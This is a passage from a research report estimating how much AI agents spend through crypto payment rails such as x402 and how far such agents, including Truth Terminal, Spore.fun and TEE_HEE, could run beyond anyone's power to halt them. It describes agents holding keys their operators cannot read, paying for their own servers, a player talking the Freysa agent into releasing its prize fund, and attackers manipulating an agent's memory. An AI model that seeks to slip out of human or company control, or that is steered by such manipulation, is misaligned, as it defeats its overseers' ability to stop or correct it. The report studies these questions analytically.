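| Who can refuse the payment | Facilitator, sequencer, issuer | An RPC provider, if the agent uses one | Nobody on a direct channel, otherwise the nodes along the route |
| Time | Seconds | 12 seconds or more | About a second |
| Fee on three cents | About 0.16 cents, which the facilitator pays | About 6 cents in the example | Close to zero once the channel is open |
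| What the buyer needs beforehand | USDC | Ether | Bitcoin locked in a channel |

Channels don't have to use bitcoin. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, has sessions that work in a similar way. According to Dune, a blockchain-data company, the money is held on the blockchain while the parties count usage elsewhere. But the sessions run on Tempo's network, so a company is still involved.

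### Refunds, disputes, identity and credit

Besides moving money, a card company checks the buyer's credit, guarantees the payment to the merchant for a time and can reverse a charge if the goods never arrive. Wang and colleagues compare this with x402, which has neither a credit line nor a way to reverse a settled payment. A buyer therefore loses these protections when it pays on a blockchain, with or without a facilitator. An agent that then switches from USDC to ether loses little further refund protection.

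A seller can still send the money back. If it refuses, the buyer has little evidence to bring to a dispute. The authorization records who paid whom and how much, but not what for. *Signed but Unbound* (2026) traces this to a random number that the buyer's software puts in each authorization, and suggests that computing the number from the order would link the payment to the order. Someone would still have to decide whether the summary was any good. The agents could lock the money in a smart contract until a third party decided, but that party would be an intermediary, even if it wasn't a company.

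Cards don't fully solve these problems for agents either. Research commissioned by Visa found no settled way to undo a bad payment when agents trade thousands of times an hour and pay other agents in turn. It is also unclear whether the agent's owner, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant should bear the loss.

Identity is also weaker. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a private key to a bearer asset because whoever has it controls the money, whereas a bank can cancel a stolen card. A seller with a bad reputation can also create a new key for free and start again. This makes lending to strangers unattractive, so buyers have to pay with money they already have. Allen and colleagues suggest making bad behavior costly, for example by requiring deposits, but someone would have to judge when a seller should lose its deposit.

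For small, repeated purchases, the prospect of future sales may be enough to keep sellers honest. Suppose a summary sells for three cents and costs two cents to produce. A seller who sends junk saves two cents once, while an honest seller earns one cent on every sale. Honesty is therefore more profitable if the seller expects at least three more orders from that buyer. The buyer risks only three cents to find out whether the seller is honest. A single purchase of $300 has no such protection, so trade without intermediaries probably suits cheap, frequent services much better than large orders.

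### Bitcoin or dollars?

Spiral's *Open-Source AI Needs to Get Serious* argues that agents outside the large AI companies need bitcoin. Spiral is the bitcoin development arm of the payments company Block, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Spiral starts from the fact that a payment fails unless buyer and seller share a payment method. Large companies are building their own methods through agreements with merchants, and if merchants adopt only those, independent agents won't be able to buy anything. USDC is open to any wallet, but Spiral objects that Coinbase collects interest on the dollars behind it and that a single private key can be used to seize funds. Bitcoin has no issuer, and anyone can open a wallet without an identity check or contract.

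One argument for stablecoins is that merchants and agents want a stable unit of account. A seller that pays for hardware and electricity in dollars and makes a 10% margin earns nothing if bitcoin falls 10% before the seller converts the payment. Allen and colleagues give predictable value as a reason for agents to use stablecoins. Visa, which has an interest in the outcome, expects stablecoins to serve for tiny payments between machines and cards for larger purchases.

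Spiral's answer to the volatility is to use services that hold dollars and convert them to bitcoin for each payment. This works, but a conversion service is a company that can refuse a customer. Agents can avoid using one by setting prices in dollars and paying in bitcoin at the current rate. Volatility then affects only the bitcoin they hold. If bitcoin fell 10%, an agent holding $20 of it would lose $2, which its owner could probably accept, while a business holding $200,000 would lose $20,000. Volatility is therefore a stronger objection to saving in bitcoin than to paying with it.

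USDC's 99.6% share of x402 value suggests a preference for dollars, but it partly reflects how the protocol works. On Base, the standard payment relies on a signed authorization that USDC's contract supports and ether doesn't, so an agent that preferred ether couldn't have used that method. Some dollar tokens, such as DAI, have no conventional issuer. Smart contracts create DAI against collateral, but some of that collateral has been USDC, which Circle can freeze.

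An agent could also usually pay in USDC and keep some bitcoin in reserve. If Circle froze its USDC, the agent could buy only from sellers that already accepted bitcoin. Spiral reports that a fair number of merchants do, including some that sell domain names or rent out servers, but many of their websites have tests designed to keep bots out.

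## How much agent commerce exists today, and how much of it could run outside company control?

AI agents probably spend between $0.1 million and $1.4 million a year through x402, the protocol for paying inside a web request. Nearly all of that is in USDC, which Circle can freeze. x402 is the best-measured kind of agent commerce, but shopping through company checkouts is probably worth far more, and companies can stop that too. The x402 figures leave out payments that agents make directly in ether or over Lightning, and nobody knows their total.

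### How much of x402 is agents buying things?

Hodge began with every payment that known facilitators settled on Base, Solana and Polygon between May 2025 and September 2026. There were 198.9 million, worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. To estimate how much of this was commerce, he removed addresses that paid themselves, then bulk flows from only one or two payers, then sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.62 million, a little under half.

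The screens miss some fake trade and remove some real trade. An operator who controls two addresses can get past the self-payment screen by paying from one to the other, and an operator with ten wallets can get a fake seller past the ten-buyer rule. That rule also removes real sellers that are new or have only a few regular customers, and it would remove two self-hosted agents that trade only with each other.

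Hodge then had to separate agents from ordinary scripts. Since both leave the same record, he gives a range. His permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. His strict test also requires the pattern to continue for months, and the payer must have either registered in the ERC-8004 registry or paid more than one seller. The strict test attributes 0.6% of the screened value to agents and the permissive test 7.5%:

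$25.62 million × 0.6% = $0.15 million

$25.62 million × 7.5% = $1.92 million

That averages between $9,600 and $120,000 a month over about 16 months. Hodge also estimates that agents moved roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026, which is near the strict, lower end of that range.

Hodge's condition that payment amounts vary is debatable. He assumes that an agent tries different services and so pays different prices, while a script uses one service repeatedly. He acknowledges that this misses agents with a single purpose. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that identical small payments at high volume can't be used to tell genuine activity from manufactured activity, since an agent that pays one service a tenth of a cent per request produces the same pattern. A script that uses a service with changing prices could also pass Hodge's test.

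The one-dollar limit may matter more. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on a Chainalysis report, payments over $1 made up 95% of x402's value by early 2026. If that's right, a test that excludes payers averaging more than a dollar leaves out most of the money by that limit alone. For example, an agent that rents a graphics processor by the hour probably wouldn't count.

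Short-lived wallets are a problem for the strict test, because an owner who creates a new wallet for every job would never have one that stayed active for months. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that in the third quarter of 2026 the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, down from 73 days in late 2025. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people set up wallets for specific tasks.

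So the true share could be outside Hodge's range, more likely above it than below. But even if agents made every payment that passed his screens, they would have spent only about $19 million a year.

### Following the money in a circle

Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busier than it is. It costs the trader almost nothing on x402 because the facilitator pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues calculate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments they found on Base would cost about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay.

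They detect it by tracing where the money goes after the sale. Suppose an operator puts $1 in each of 1,000 wallets, the wallets all buy from one seller, and the seller sends the $1,000 back to the operator. Each payment looks normal, but the operator ends up with the money it started with. Companies that manage wallets for agents routinely fund many of them from one account, so that alone isn't suspicious. But an honest seller has no reason to return its revenue to whoever funded its customers.

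Ling and colleagues studied x402 payments on Base from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. They found that 21.2% of the payments, accounting for 54.1% of the value, were fictitious: either the payer and seller were the same wallet, or the money never left a closed group of linked wallets. Another 63.8% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets that wasn't completely closed. Some of these may be legitimate bookkeeping by a wallet company, but they aren't evidence that independent buyers were using x402. The remaining 15% went to someone outside the payer's group or came from a payer in no known group.

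This leaves a wide range for genuine commerce. At most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalog. The lower figure is close to Hodge's strict estimate only by coincidence, since it covers payments from anyone to an identifiable seller, while his covers payments from probable agents to any seller that passed his screens.

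### Why the published totals differ

*The honest number behind AI agent payments* (Levine, March 2026) compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg had reported $24 million, citing the x402 project's own website. The analytics firm Allium found about $3 million on the blockchains. Lucas Shin of Artemis, another analytics firm, got $1.6 million after filtering out wallets that repeatedly paid themselves or moved funds in a circle. Levine works for the venture capital firm a16z, so he had little reason to choose the smallest number.

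| Source | Period and networks | Payments | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, on Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Everything known facilitators settled |
| Hodge, after screening | Same | Not given | $25.6 million | Likely commerce, including purchases by scripts |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, on Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | USDC payments submitted by listed facilitators |
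| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | Mid-2025 to September 2026, on Base | Over 138 million | Not given | Number of x402 payments |
| Visa, with Artemis data | May 2025 to April 21, 2026, mostly on Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 payments minus known wash trades and tests |
| x402 website, in Levine | 30 days | Not given | $24 million | The project's own total |
| Allium, in Levine | Same 30 days | Not given | $3 million | Payments found on the blockchains |
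| Artemis, in Levine | Same 30 days | Not given | $1.6 million | Allium's period, minus wash trades |

Chainalysis's count of 138 million payments could correspond to almost any dollar total, because a payment of a hundredth of a cent counts as much as one of $100. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The count is also cumulative, so it would keep rising even if monthly activity were falling. Ling and colleagues had already counted 136.7 million payments on Base by June 23. The two counts probably used different rules, because otherwise Base would have added fewer than two million payments in the following three months, which seems too few.

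The adjusted figures don't fully agree either. Visa's total works out to about 14 cents per payment, but its article gives the average as a fraction of a cent. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* also uses Artemis data and gives a peak of 4.85 million payments in a month. A year at that peak would total 58 million, about half of Visa's 109.6 million. Presumably Artemis has changed its filter or applied a lighter one to the payment count.

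The $24 million figure is the hardest to believe, because sources give it for three different periods. *A402* (2026), which proposes a payment system to replace x402, gives it as the total for x402's first seven months. Levine found it given for 30 days in early 2026, and iProUP gives it for 30 days in July, with about 75 million payments. If all three were right, x402 would have handled $72 million, well over the $52.7 million that Hodge found for its whole history. The 30-day figure may come from the peak in November 2025 and have been repeated since. Cryptopolitan, a crypto newsletter, puts the record week that month at just over $10 million. If so, the estimate of 800 payments per buyer from the same snapshot would describe a speculative boom, not ordinary use.

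x402's value has fallen a long way since that boom. According to CryptoSlate, Artemis's adjusted total dropped from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. In the August week that Cryptopolitan reports, the unadjusted total was about $368,000 across four networks. Hodge attributes much of the late-2025 volume to speculation that looked like people creating meme tokens, and FintecDaily names one, PING, which buyers could only create by paying through x402. The remaining payments are small, averaging just under 4 cents in that August week.

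### How much could no issuer freeze?

In Hodge's data, $52.47 million of the $52.68 million settled through x402 over 16 months was in USDC, which Circle can freeze. That leaves at most about $210,000, or $13,000 a month, that Circle could not have frozen. Some of it may have been in other stablecoins, which their issuers can usually freeze too.

Agents could account for anywhere from none to all of the $0.21 million. If they used the same mix of currencies as everyone else, they would have spent between $600 and $7,700 in something other than USDC. Known facilitators handled all of these payments, so a company could have refused any of them. Refusing a payment gives a company less control than freezing USDC, though, because a seller can switch to another facilitator but a buyer can't replace frozen USDC.

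The bound doesn't distinguish agents by where they ran. A USDC payment looks the same whether the agent runs on its owner's laptop or on a rented server, so some of Hodge's agents may well have been self-hosted.

The x402 total also depends on knowing who the facilitators are. Xiong and colleagues point out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer made by signed authorization. When Ling and colleagues counted all such transfers on Base, the number rose by less than 3%, to 140.3 million, but the value rose from $44.1 million to $772.1 million. The extra $728 million would include any x402 payments to sellers that submit their own authorizations instead of using a facilitator, along with a great many transfers unrelated to x402. This makes the x402 total less certain, but it doesn't affect the point about Circle, because all of this money is in USDC.

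### Payments outside the counts

Agents can also pay outside x402, so an upper bound on x402 payments doesn't cover all agent payments. An agent that sends ether straight to a seller leaves a public record, but it looks like any other ether transfer, and a list of facilitators doesn't help identify it. Tiny payments of this kind are probably rare, because the network fee can exceed the price. The fee matters less for larger transfers, and since total value depends mostly on those, a few agents moving substantial sums could matter more than all of x402.

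Lightning hides more, since payments within a channel never reach the blockchain. The amount locked in a channel doesn't reveal their total, because two agents paying each other back and forth can move thousands of dollars over time through a channel holding $10. *A402* hides payments by design, moving them into private channels and combining several channels' settlements into one transaction, so an observer sees only total balances.

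Standard datasets also leave out some payments that aren't secret. Dune and Hodge both cover x402 on Base, Polygon and Solana, but not on Algorand, which carried 14% of the value in Cryptopolitan's August week. For the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, Dune counts only payments on Tempo's network, though CryptoSlate notes that the protocol can also use cards and Lightning. The protocol's visible payments are tiny so far, with Visa reporting a total of about $25,000 in the first few weeks after the protocol's launch in March 2026.

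The 0.4% of x402 value outside USDC can't be applied to agent commerce in general. It may be too low because people who want payments that no company can stop have good reason to avoid x402. But people who let an agent use a credit card also avoid x402, and there are probably many more of them. Leaving out their spending almost certainly has the larger effect by value today, which would put the true share below 0.4%.

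### What agents buy

Most identifiable purchases are of online services. Levine's examples are browser sessions from Browserbase, images from Freepik and web scraping from Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query. Sales teams' agents use StableEnrich to look up potential customers. Levine bought the data for his own article through x402 for 47 cents.

All of these sellers are companies, and the three he names first also accept cards. Relying on companies limits what a self-hosted agent could do after a halt, even if its own money and model were safe. For example, it couldn't use its bitcoin to buy search results from a company that had stopped serving it.

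Purchases of model inference would show the most direct dependence on companies. FintecDaily says inference is the largest category in Chainalysis's data, which is plausible, but its account is secondhand and the other accounts of the report don't confirm the ranking. Grigera Naón mentions computing power, live web data and code tools, and the Turkish article *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* lists inference along with data services, financial analysis and code checks, but neither ranks them. The widely repeated 88.1% is the share of inference payments with a known location that came from American wallets, not inference's share of all payments.

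FintecDaily's other figures give some support to the idea that Chinese developers run their own models. Chinese wallets made 0.1% of the inference payments, but 46.7% of the payments for financial data and around 90% of those for code audits, mostly to AgentLISA, a service that checks smart contracts for flaws. So Chinese developers use x402 but buy almost no inference with it. They might be running open-weight models themselves, as Chainalysis's head of research suggested, or paying Chinese hosting companies in some other way.

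There are far more advertisements than sales. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services on the Base blockchain listed in Coinbase's catalog, but the listings used only 811 distinct payment addresses. Two publishers had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates and had earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median total among those was $3.96. When the researchers sent a request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings, just over half replied with a price.

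A few payers and sellers account for nearly everything else. Ling and colleagues found a Gini coefficient above 0.98 on x402. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one participant has it all. Hodge found that a single payment contract dominated identifiable commerce on Base in the first half of 2026, and that AI services returned mid-year mainly through one payment router. One large operator's decision could therefore change these totals more than thousands of ordinary agents could.

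### Shopping and trading through companies

Agents that shop for people on ordinary websites handle much larger sums. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* quotes a forecast by the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. That is about a thousand times the top of Hodge's range, converted to a yearly rate. The eMarketer figure is a forecast and includes physical goods and other retail purchases that x402 was never meant for, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of where agents spend the most money.

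These purchases go through checkouts that companies control. OpenAI has launched a wallet for ChatGPT that pays through retailers' checkouts, and Walmart lets customers limit an agent's spending to $50, $100 or $200. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its retail site.

Trading by agents through brokers such as Robinhood is harder to estimate. The number of accounts connected to agents would be a poor measure, because an account may be idle or its agent may only give advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether AI trading is profitable and finds few audited records of systems trading real money. Zhu and Cai also warn that a platform's connection for placing orders proves only that the connection exists.

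It wouldn't take many active accounts to exceed x402, though. An agent that placed $10,000 of orders a month would trade $120,000 a year, slightly more than Hodge's strict estimate for all x402 agents combined. The comparison is a little unfair, since a trader can trade the same money many times, while a buyer of web data spends it once. But the amount traded matters more for a cascade, because orders move prices. The broker can refuse those orders or close the account, so this activity is within company control even if the agent's model runs at home.

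### What would it take to reach $1 billion a year?

The value outside company control depends on two things:

value outside company control = total agent payments × share outside company control

A payment counts here as outside company control only if a self-hosted agent makes it in money that no issuer can freeze. If self-hosted agents made 10% of all payments by value, and a tenth of their spending was in ether or bitcoin, 1% of payments by value would be outside company control. Self-hosted agents' share of payments can therefore grow a good deal without adding much to the share outside company control if they keep paying in USDC, which its issuer can freeze.

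The table shows how much agents would have to spend in total for the part outside company control to reach $1 billion a year. The starting point is about $19 million a year for all of x402, which is Cryptopolitan's figure for one week in August multiplied by 52. This overstates agent spending because it includes scripts and wash trades. The first row uses 0.4%, the share of x402 value outside USDC. That probably overstates the share of x402 outside company control today, because not all of that money came from self-hosted agents.

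| Share outside company control | Total agent payments needed | Growth from August 2026 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $250 billion a year | 13,000 times | 13.7 |
| 1% | $100 billion | 5,200 times | 12.4 |
| 10% | $10 billion | 520 times | 9.0 |
| 50% | $2 billion | 105 times | 6.7 |

If the share was 10%, it would take nine years with payments doubling every year, or three years with payments doubling every four months. Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, expects exponential growth because more buyers attract more sellers. The number of payments has grown enormously since mid-2025, but their adjusted dollar value fell by 77% between November and May, so the value has no steady trend to extrapolate.

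CryptoSlate's most optimistic scenario is 30 million adjusted payments a month. At May's average of about 41 cents each, those payments would total $148 million a year. Even if all of them were outside company control, that is less than a sixth of $1 billion. At 10 cents each, reaching $1 billion would take 10 billion payments a year, about 20 times the rate in Cryptopolitan's August week.

The consulting firm McKinsey estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of retail sales worldwide by 2030, according to CryptoSlate. That makes $1 billion look much easier to reach, since it is only 1/3,000 of the lower figure. But most of that growth would probably go through cards and company checkouts, because shoppers who may want a refund have little reason to pay in bitcoin.

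Spending is more likely to reach $1 billion a year quickly through large transfers than through small ones. Ten million agents spending $100 a year each would reach that total, but so would 1,000 agents spending $1 million each, and the owners of those 1,000 agents would more plausibly have the money for their own servers and a reason to avoid companies.

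## Did the AI agents with crypto wallets of 2024 and 2025 run on their own?

Most of the agents probably didn't run on their own. Truth Terminal, the agent that started the boom, had an owner who chose among its outputs and managed its wallet. Thousands of agents followed, but people who built the two main platforms said few of them could trade by themselves. A handful held private keys that their operators couldn't read, but these agents ran on servers that somebody could switch off.

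### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B on about 500 strange conversations between copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The forum post *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events* dates the chatbot's first post to June 17, 2024. In July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which he sent to Ayrey's wallet.

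On October 10, Truth Terminal posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus. About an hour later, an X user linked the bot to GOAT, a new token named after the species. Somebody had launched it on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed GOAT, and it said yes. Traders eventually pushed the token's total value past $1 billion. The bot's own allocation was worth more than $1 million, so some people called it the first AI millionaire.

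According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the bot could only produce text and memes, so it could not have created or traded the token. The same page quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would later transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes the bot as managing its own wallet, but Ayrey's statement is better evidence.

It is less clear who controlled the posts. According to the forum timeline, the bot posted autonomously through typed commands, while Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that Ayrey approved each post. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said he selected among branches of the model's output. He also insisted that he didn't write the posts, which could be true even if he picked them.

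### Agents as a product

Several projects soon offered tools for making similar agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined value of blockchain-based AI agents reached about $8.6 billion in December 2024. Hu and colleagues put it at $10 billion. Both figures are the market value of tokens, not money that agents controlled.

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents. It was popularized in October 2024 by ai16z, a DAO (an organization whose members use tokens to vote on shared funds), along with ai16z's own trading agent. When a message reaches an ElizaOS agent, the software adds information such as wallet balances and prices, and the language model then picks an action. Trading is an optional add-on, so some ElizaOS agents couldn't trade.

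Virtuals Protocol is a platform on the Base blockchain where developers launch an agent and a token together. More than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. Each agent gets an NFT, a unique blockchain token, with its own wallet attached. Under the standard Virtuals uses, whoever owns the NFT controls the wallet, so an "agent's wallet" may belong to a person.

AIXBT, one of the best known of these agents, posted trading ideas on social media. In November 2025 its token had 421,080 holders, but its wallet held only $3,393, so any effect it had on markets came almost entirely from people who followed its advice.

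Freysa was more a game than a business. Players paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize fund and was instructed never to release it. One player eventually persuaded the agent to pay out, without needing its private key.

### Why the blockchain can't show who signed

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) is the most thorough study of what these agents did. The researchers started with 1,900 AI-related crypto projects, classified 1,035 as trading or investment agents, and examined ten in detail. Only three actively traded pooled funds: ai16z's agent, a Virtuals agent called Axelrod, and Alpha Arena, a public contest in which language models traded $42,400 of the organizer's money. Two others put money into passive strategies, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades.

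Yu and colleagues chose large projects that covered a range of strategies, so three out of ten isn't an estimate for the whole market. They also left out trading bots that people host themselves, such as Hummingbot and Freqtrade. Their results therefore describe agents that companies and teams offered to the public, and provide little evidence about the ones that would be hardest to halt.

Even for the three active traders, they couldn't confirm that software made the decisions. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the private key, so a token swap chosen by an agent leaves the same record as one a developer enters by hand. Trading at all hours suggests software, but an ordinary script trades at night too, and a person may be approving an agent's suggestions. ElizaOS's source code doesn't settle the question either, because outsiders can't see which add-ons a particular agent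 uses.

The platforms' developers made modest claims about what the agents could do. The ElizaOS team told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Members of the Virtuals team said most agents on their platform were basic connections to outside services. Both teams had a commercial reason to claim more, which makes these admissions fairly convincing.

### Keys that the operator can't read

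A trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide some of the missing proof. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains how this works for TEE_HEE, an X bot that the AI company built with the blockchain research group Flashbots. When the program starts inside the TEE, it generates a private key for its Ethereum wallet and never sends the key out. The processor then issues an attestation, a signed statement that contains a fingerprint of the software. The attestation also contains data supplied by the software, which can include the public key for checking the wallet's signatures. Anyone can build the program from the published source code and compare fingerprints. If they match and the attestation's signature traces back to Intel, the chip's maker, then that program made the key.

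The X account took more work because the developers had created it and knew the password. The program logged in from inside the TEE, replaced the passwords for the account and its email address, and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions. After seven days it released the login details to the developers so they could recover the account if something went wrong.

The attestation only identifies a program, so somebody still has to read the code to check that it doesn't leak the key or accept commands from its developer. The attestation also depends on Intel's chip keeping data secret and on Intel's signature being genuine. It doesn't cover the language model, which TEE_HEE reached through OpenRouter, so a dishonest model provider could have told the bot what to do without seeing the key. The team could also have unplugged the machine, as Nous Research admits.

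Spore.fun applied the same idea to agents that were supposed to cover their own costs. The team behind Phala, a network that rents out servers with TEEs, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for four months. Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside Phala's TEEs, launched a token on pump.fun and paid its server rent from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut down.

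The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By May 18, 2025, all 13 descendants were dead, and the original had $114,072 in its wallet. The main threat was snipers, which were bots or traders that watched the wallets funding each launch and bought the first tokens in the same block. Spore.fun changed its launch procedure twice to evade them. Its developers presumably wrote the new procedures, although one of its rules was that only AI could create AI. People who held tokens also voted on the characteristics of the next generation, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025).

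*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) cites Spore.fun as an example of agents with "no human able to reach in and stop them". But a developer who worked on Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch, and that the server stopped running an agent if its token lost value for two weeks. So people who sold the token could help shut the agent down without access to its key.

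Even when the key was sealed in a TEE, outsiders could also influence an agent through its memory, which stored messages from other X users. The same developer described how attackers kept mentioning a token until the agent acted as though it owned some.

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had experience deploying such agents and analyzed ten recorded talks. Several interviewees wanted TEEs so that investors wouldn't have to trust a human operator. One pointed out that if agents hold the keys, people can't dump the agents' tokens on the market. But another said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or API access. The interviewees came largely from the industry, so they had little reason to exaggerate that weakness.

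TEEs also make updates and hardware failures harder to handle. If the only copy of a key is in one machine, no one can move the money after that machine fails. The Spore.fun developer described a key management system that addresses this and lets one keyholder, a group of keyholders or a DAO's voting rules control updates. Whoever controls updates could presumably approve a new version of the program that hands over the money.

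### Who could have stopped them?

| Agent | Who could sign for the money | Model | Where it ran | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey | Llama 3.1 70B with further training | Unknown | Ayrey; X could have closed its account |
| ai16z's trading agent | Unknown whether software or people | Unknown; ElizaOS lets developers choose | Unknown | The team that operated it |
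| Agents on Virtuals | Whoever owned the agent's NFT | Varied | Varied, often unknown; wallets on Base | The developer, and probably Virtuals for agents that used its services |
| AIXBT | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; wallet on Base | Presumably its team; X could have closed its account |
| Freysa | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, presumably its makers |
| Spore.fun | The program inside the TEE | Unknown | Phala's servers | Phala, or the kill switch |
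| TEE_HEE | The program inside the TEE | Models reached through OpenRouter | One machine with an Intel chip | Whoever ran the machine; OpenRouter could have cut off its model |

None of the seven is a documented case of an agent running on its owner's hardware with a local model and its own key. Truth Terminal used an open-weight model, which Meta couldn't have withdrawn, but a person controlled the money. In Spore.fun the program controlled the money, but the agents depended on Phala's servers. There could be a more independent agent among those with unknown entries, though a project that depended on investors' enthusiasm for autonomy would probably have advertised that independence.

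### Who sold when the tokens collapsed?

The tokens of investment agents fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, according to Yu and colleagues. SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, which many of the agents used, fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period. The collapse of the agents' tokens would be an early example of a cascade in which agents' sales trigger further sales only if agents did much of the selling.

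Yu and colleagues analyzed the treasuries of 11 projects and 925,323 wallets that held their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a net $191.7 million, while the treasuries had gained a net $34.3 million. Among the 259,016 profitable wallets, the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. That implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, so most of the money that some holders lost went to other holders.

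The $191.7 million figure depends heavily on a few wallets. One project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of it with only 1% of the wallets, based on multiplying each project's number of holders by its average loss. A single wallet there lost $56.7 million. The method counts any tokens that arrive in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price, so someone who received free tokens near the peak would show a large loss without having spent anything. The typical holder lost between nothing and $30, depending on the project. The paper also gives two different figures for the peak of holders' combined gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. The 93% fall comes from market prices and doesn't depend on these wallet calculations.

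The agents' treasuries were small compared with the total value of their tokens. For the ten projects whose peaks Yu and colleagues list, the treasuries' peak values add up to $27 million and the tokens' to $3.26 billion. ai16z's treasury peaked at $23 million and its token's total value at $2.7 billion.

This comparison doesn't rule out agents as the cause, because a token's total value is just its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. A fairly small sale can bring that price down. Many of these tokens trade in pools, smart contracts that hold a supply of the token and a supply of another currency. In the simplest design, with *x* tokens and *y* dollars in the pool,

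*x* × *y* = constant

price = *y* ÷ *x*

Sellers add tokens to the pool and take out dollars. To cut the price by 93%, they need to reduce the pool's dollars, *y*, to √0.07, or about 26%, of the starting amount. If the pool started with $10 million in dollars, taking out about $7.4 million would be enough, even if the token's total value had been $2.7 billion. This ignores fees and new buyers. Sales from a $23 million treasury could therefore have caused a crash if the treasury had held enough of the right token and the sales had been quick.

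The timing suggests that people, rather than agents, drove the price swings. Seven of the ten tokens peaked between December 26, 2024 and January 14, 2025, although the projects had different teams and holdings. Yu and colleagues attribute this to enthusiasm for AI tokens as a group, which rose and then faded. In nearly every case the treasury's value peaked after the token's price did, which would be surprising if agents had sold out at the top. And since few of the agents seem to have traded by themselves, few could have started a chain of sales.

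Some of the sellers were probably still software. Snipers at Spore.fun included automated bots, and many holders may have used scripts to sell when the price fell. But neither is the kind of AI agent these projects advertised. Yu and colleagues used daily balances, so they couldn't tell whether one sale triggered another minutes later. Their method also can't distinguish a sale from a transfer to another wallet.

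So people probably drove most of the collapse, perhaps with help from simple bots. The collapse is therefore a poor test of whether AI agents would cause a cascade. It does show that halting agents might not stop one, because holders could have kept selling in the pools even with every agent switched off. At Spore.fun the effect ran the other way, and falling prices shut down the agents.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

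By early 2026, attention had moved from agents with tokens to agents that do jobs. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, popularized what its users call a heartbeat: at set intervals, the agent wakes up, checks for tasks and does them. Qu and colleagues report that people have tried it for trading and freelance work. Every heartbeat uses the model, though, and the owner pays for that use. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* notes that running a model locally would avoid this cost but isn't realistic for most hobbyists.

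In a project called Conway, the agent is meant to pay the bill itself. Conway's agent template, the Automaton, checks its wallet at each heartbeat, cuts back when money is short and stops when the balance reaches zero. Conway calls this approach Web 4.0, a term that Xia and colleagues use more broadly for an internet whose main participants are AI agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by topping up its wallet, though this presumably requires a surviving copy of the program.

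Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that agents like these put more distance between people and the AI that acts for them, and said Ethereum should provide guardrails instead. The developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of experiment that has moved crypto forward before. Bankless partly agreed with both and suggested testing the idea in controlled settings.

The Automaton gets its servers and model inference from Conway Cloud, which takes stablecoins and doesn't ask for an account or proof of identity. Venice.ai similarly sells inference from open-weight models for cryptocurrency. An agent can therefore buy computing power without a person signing up, but either seller can turn a customer away or close down. Bankless had no evidence that Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

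## What do blockchain arbitrage bots show about a machine market that no one can halt?

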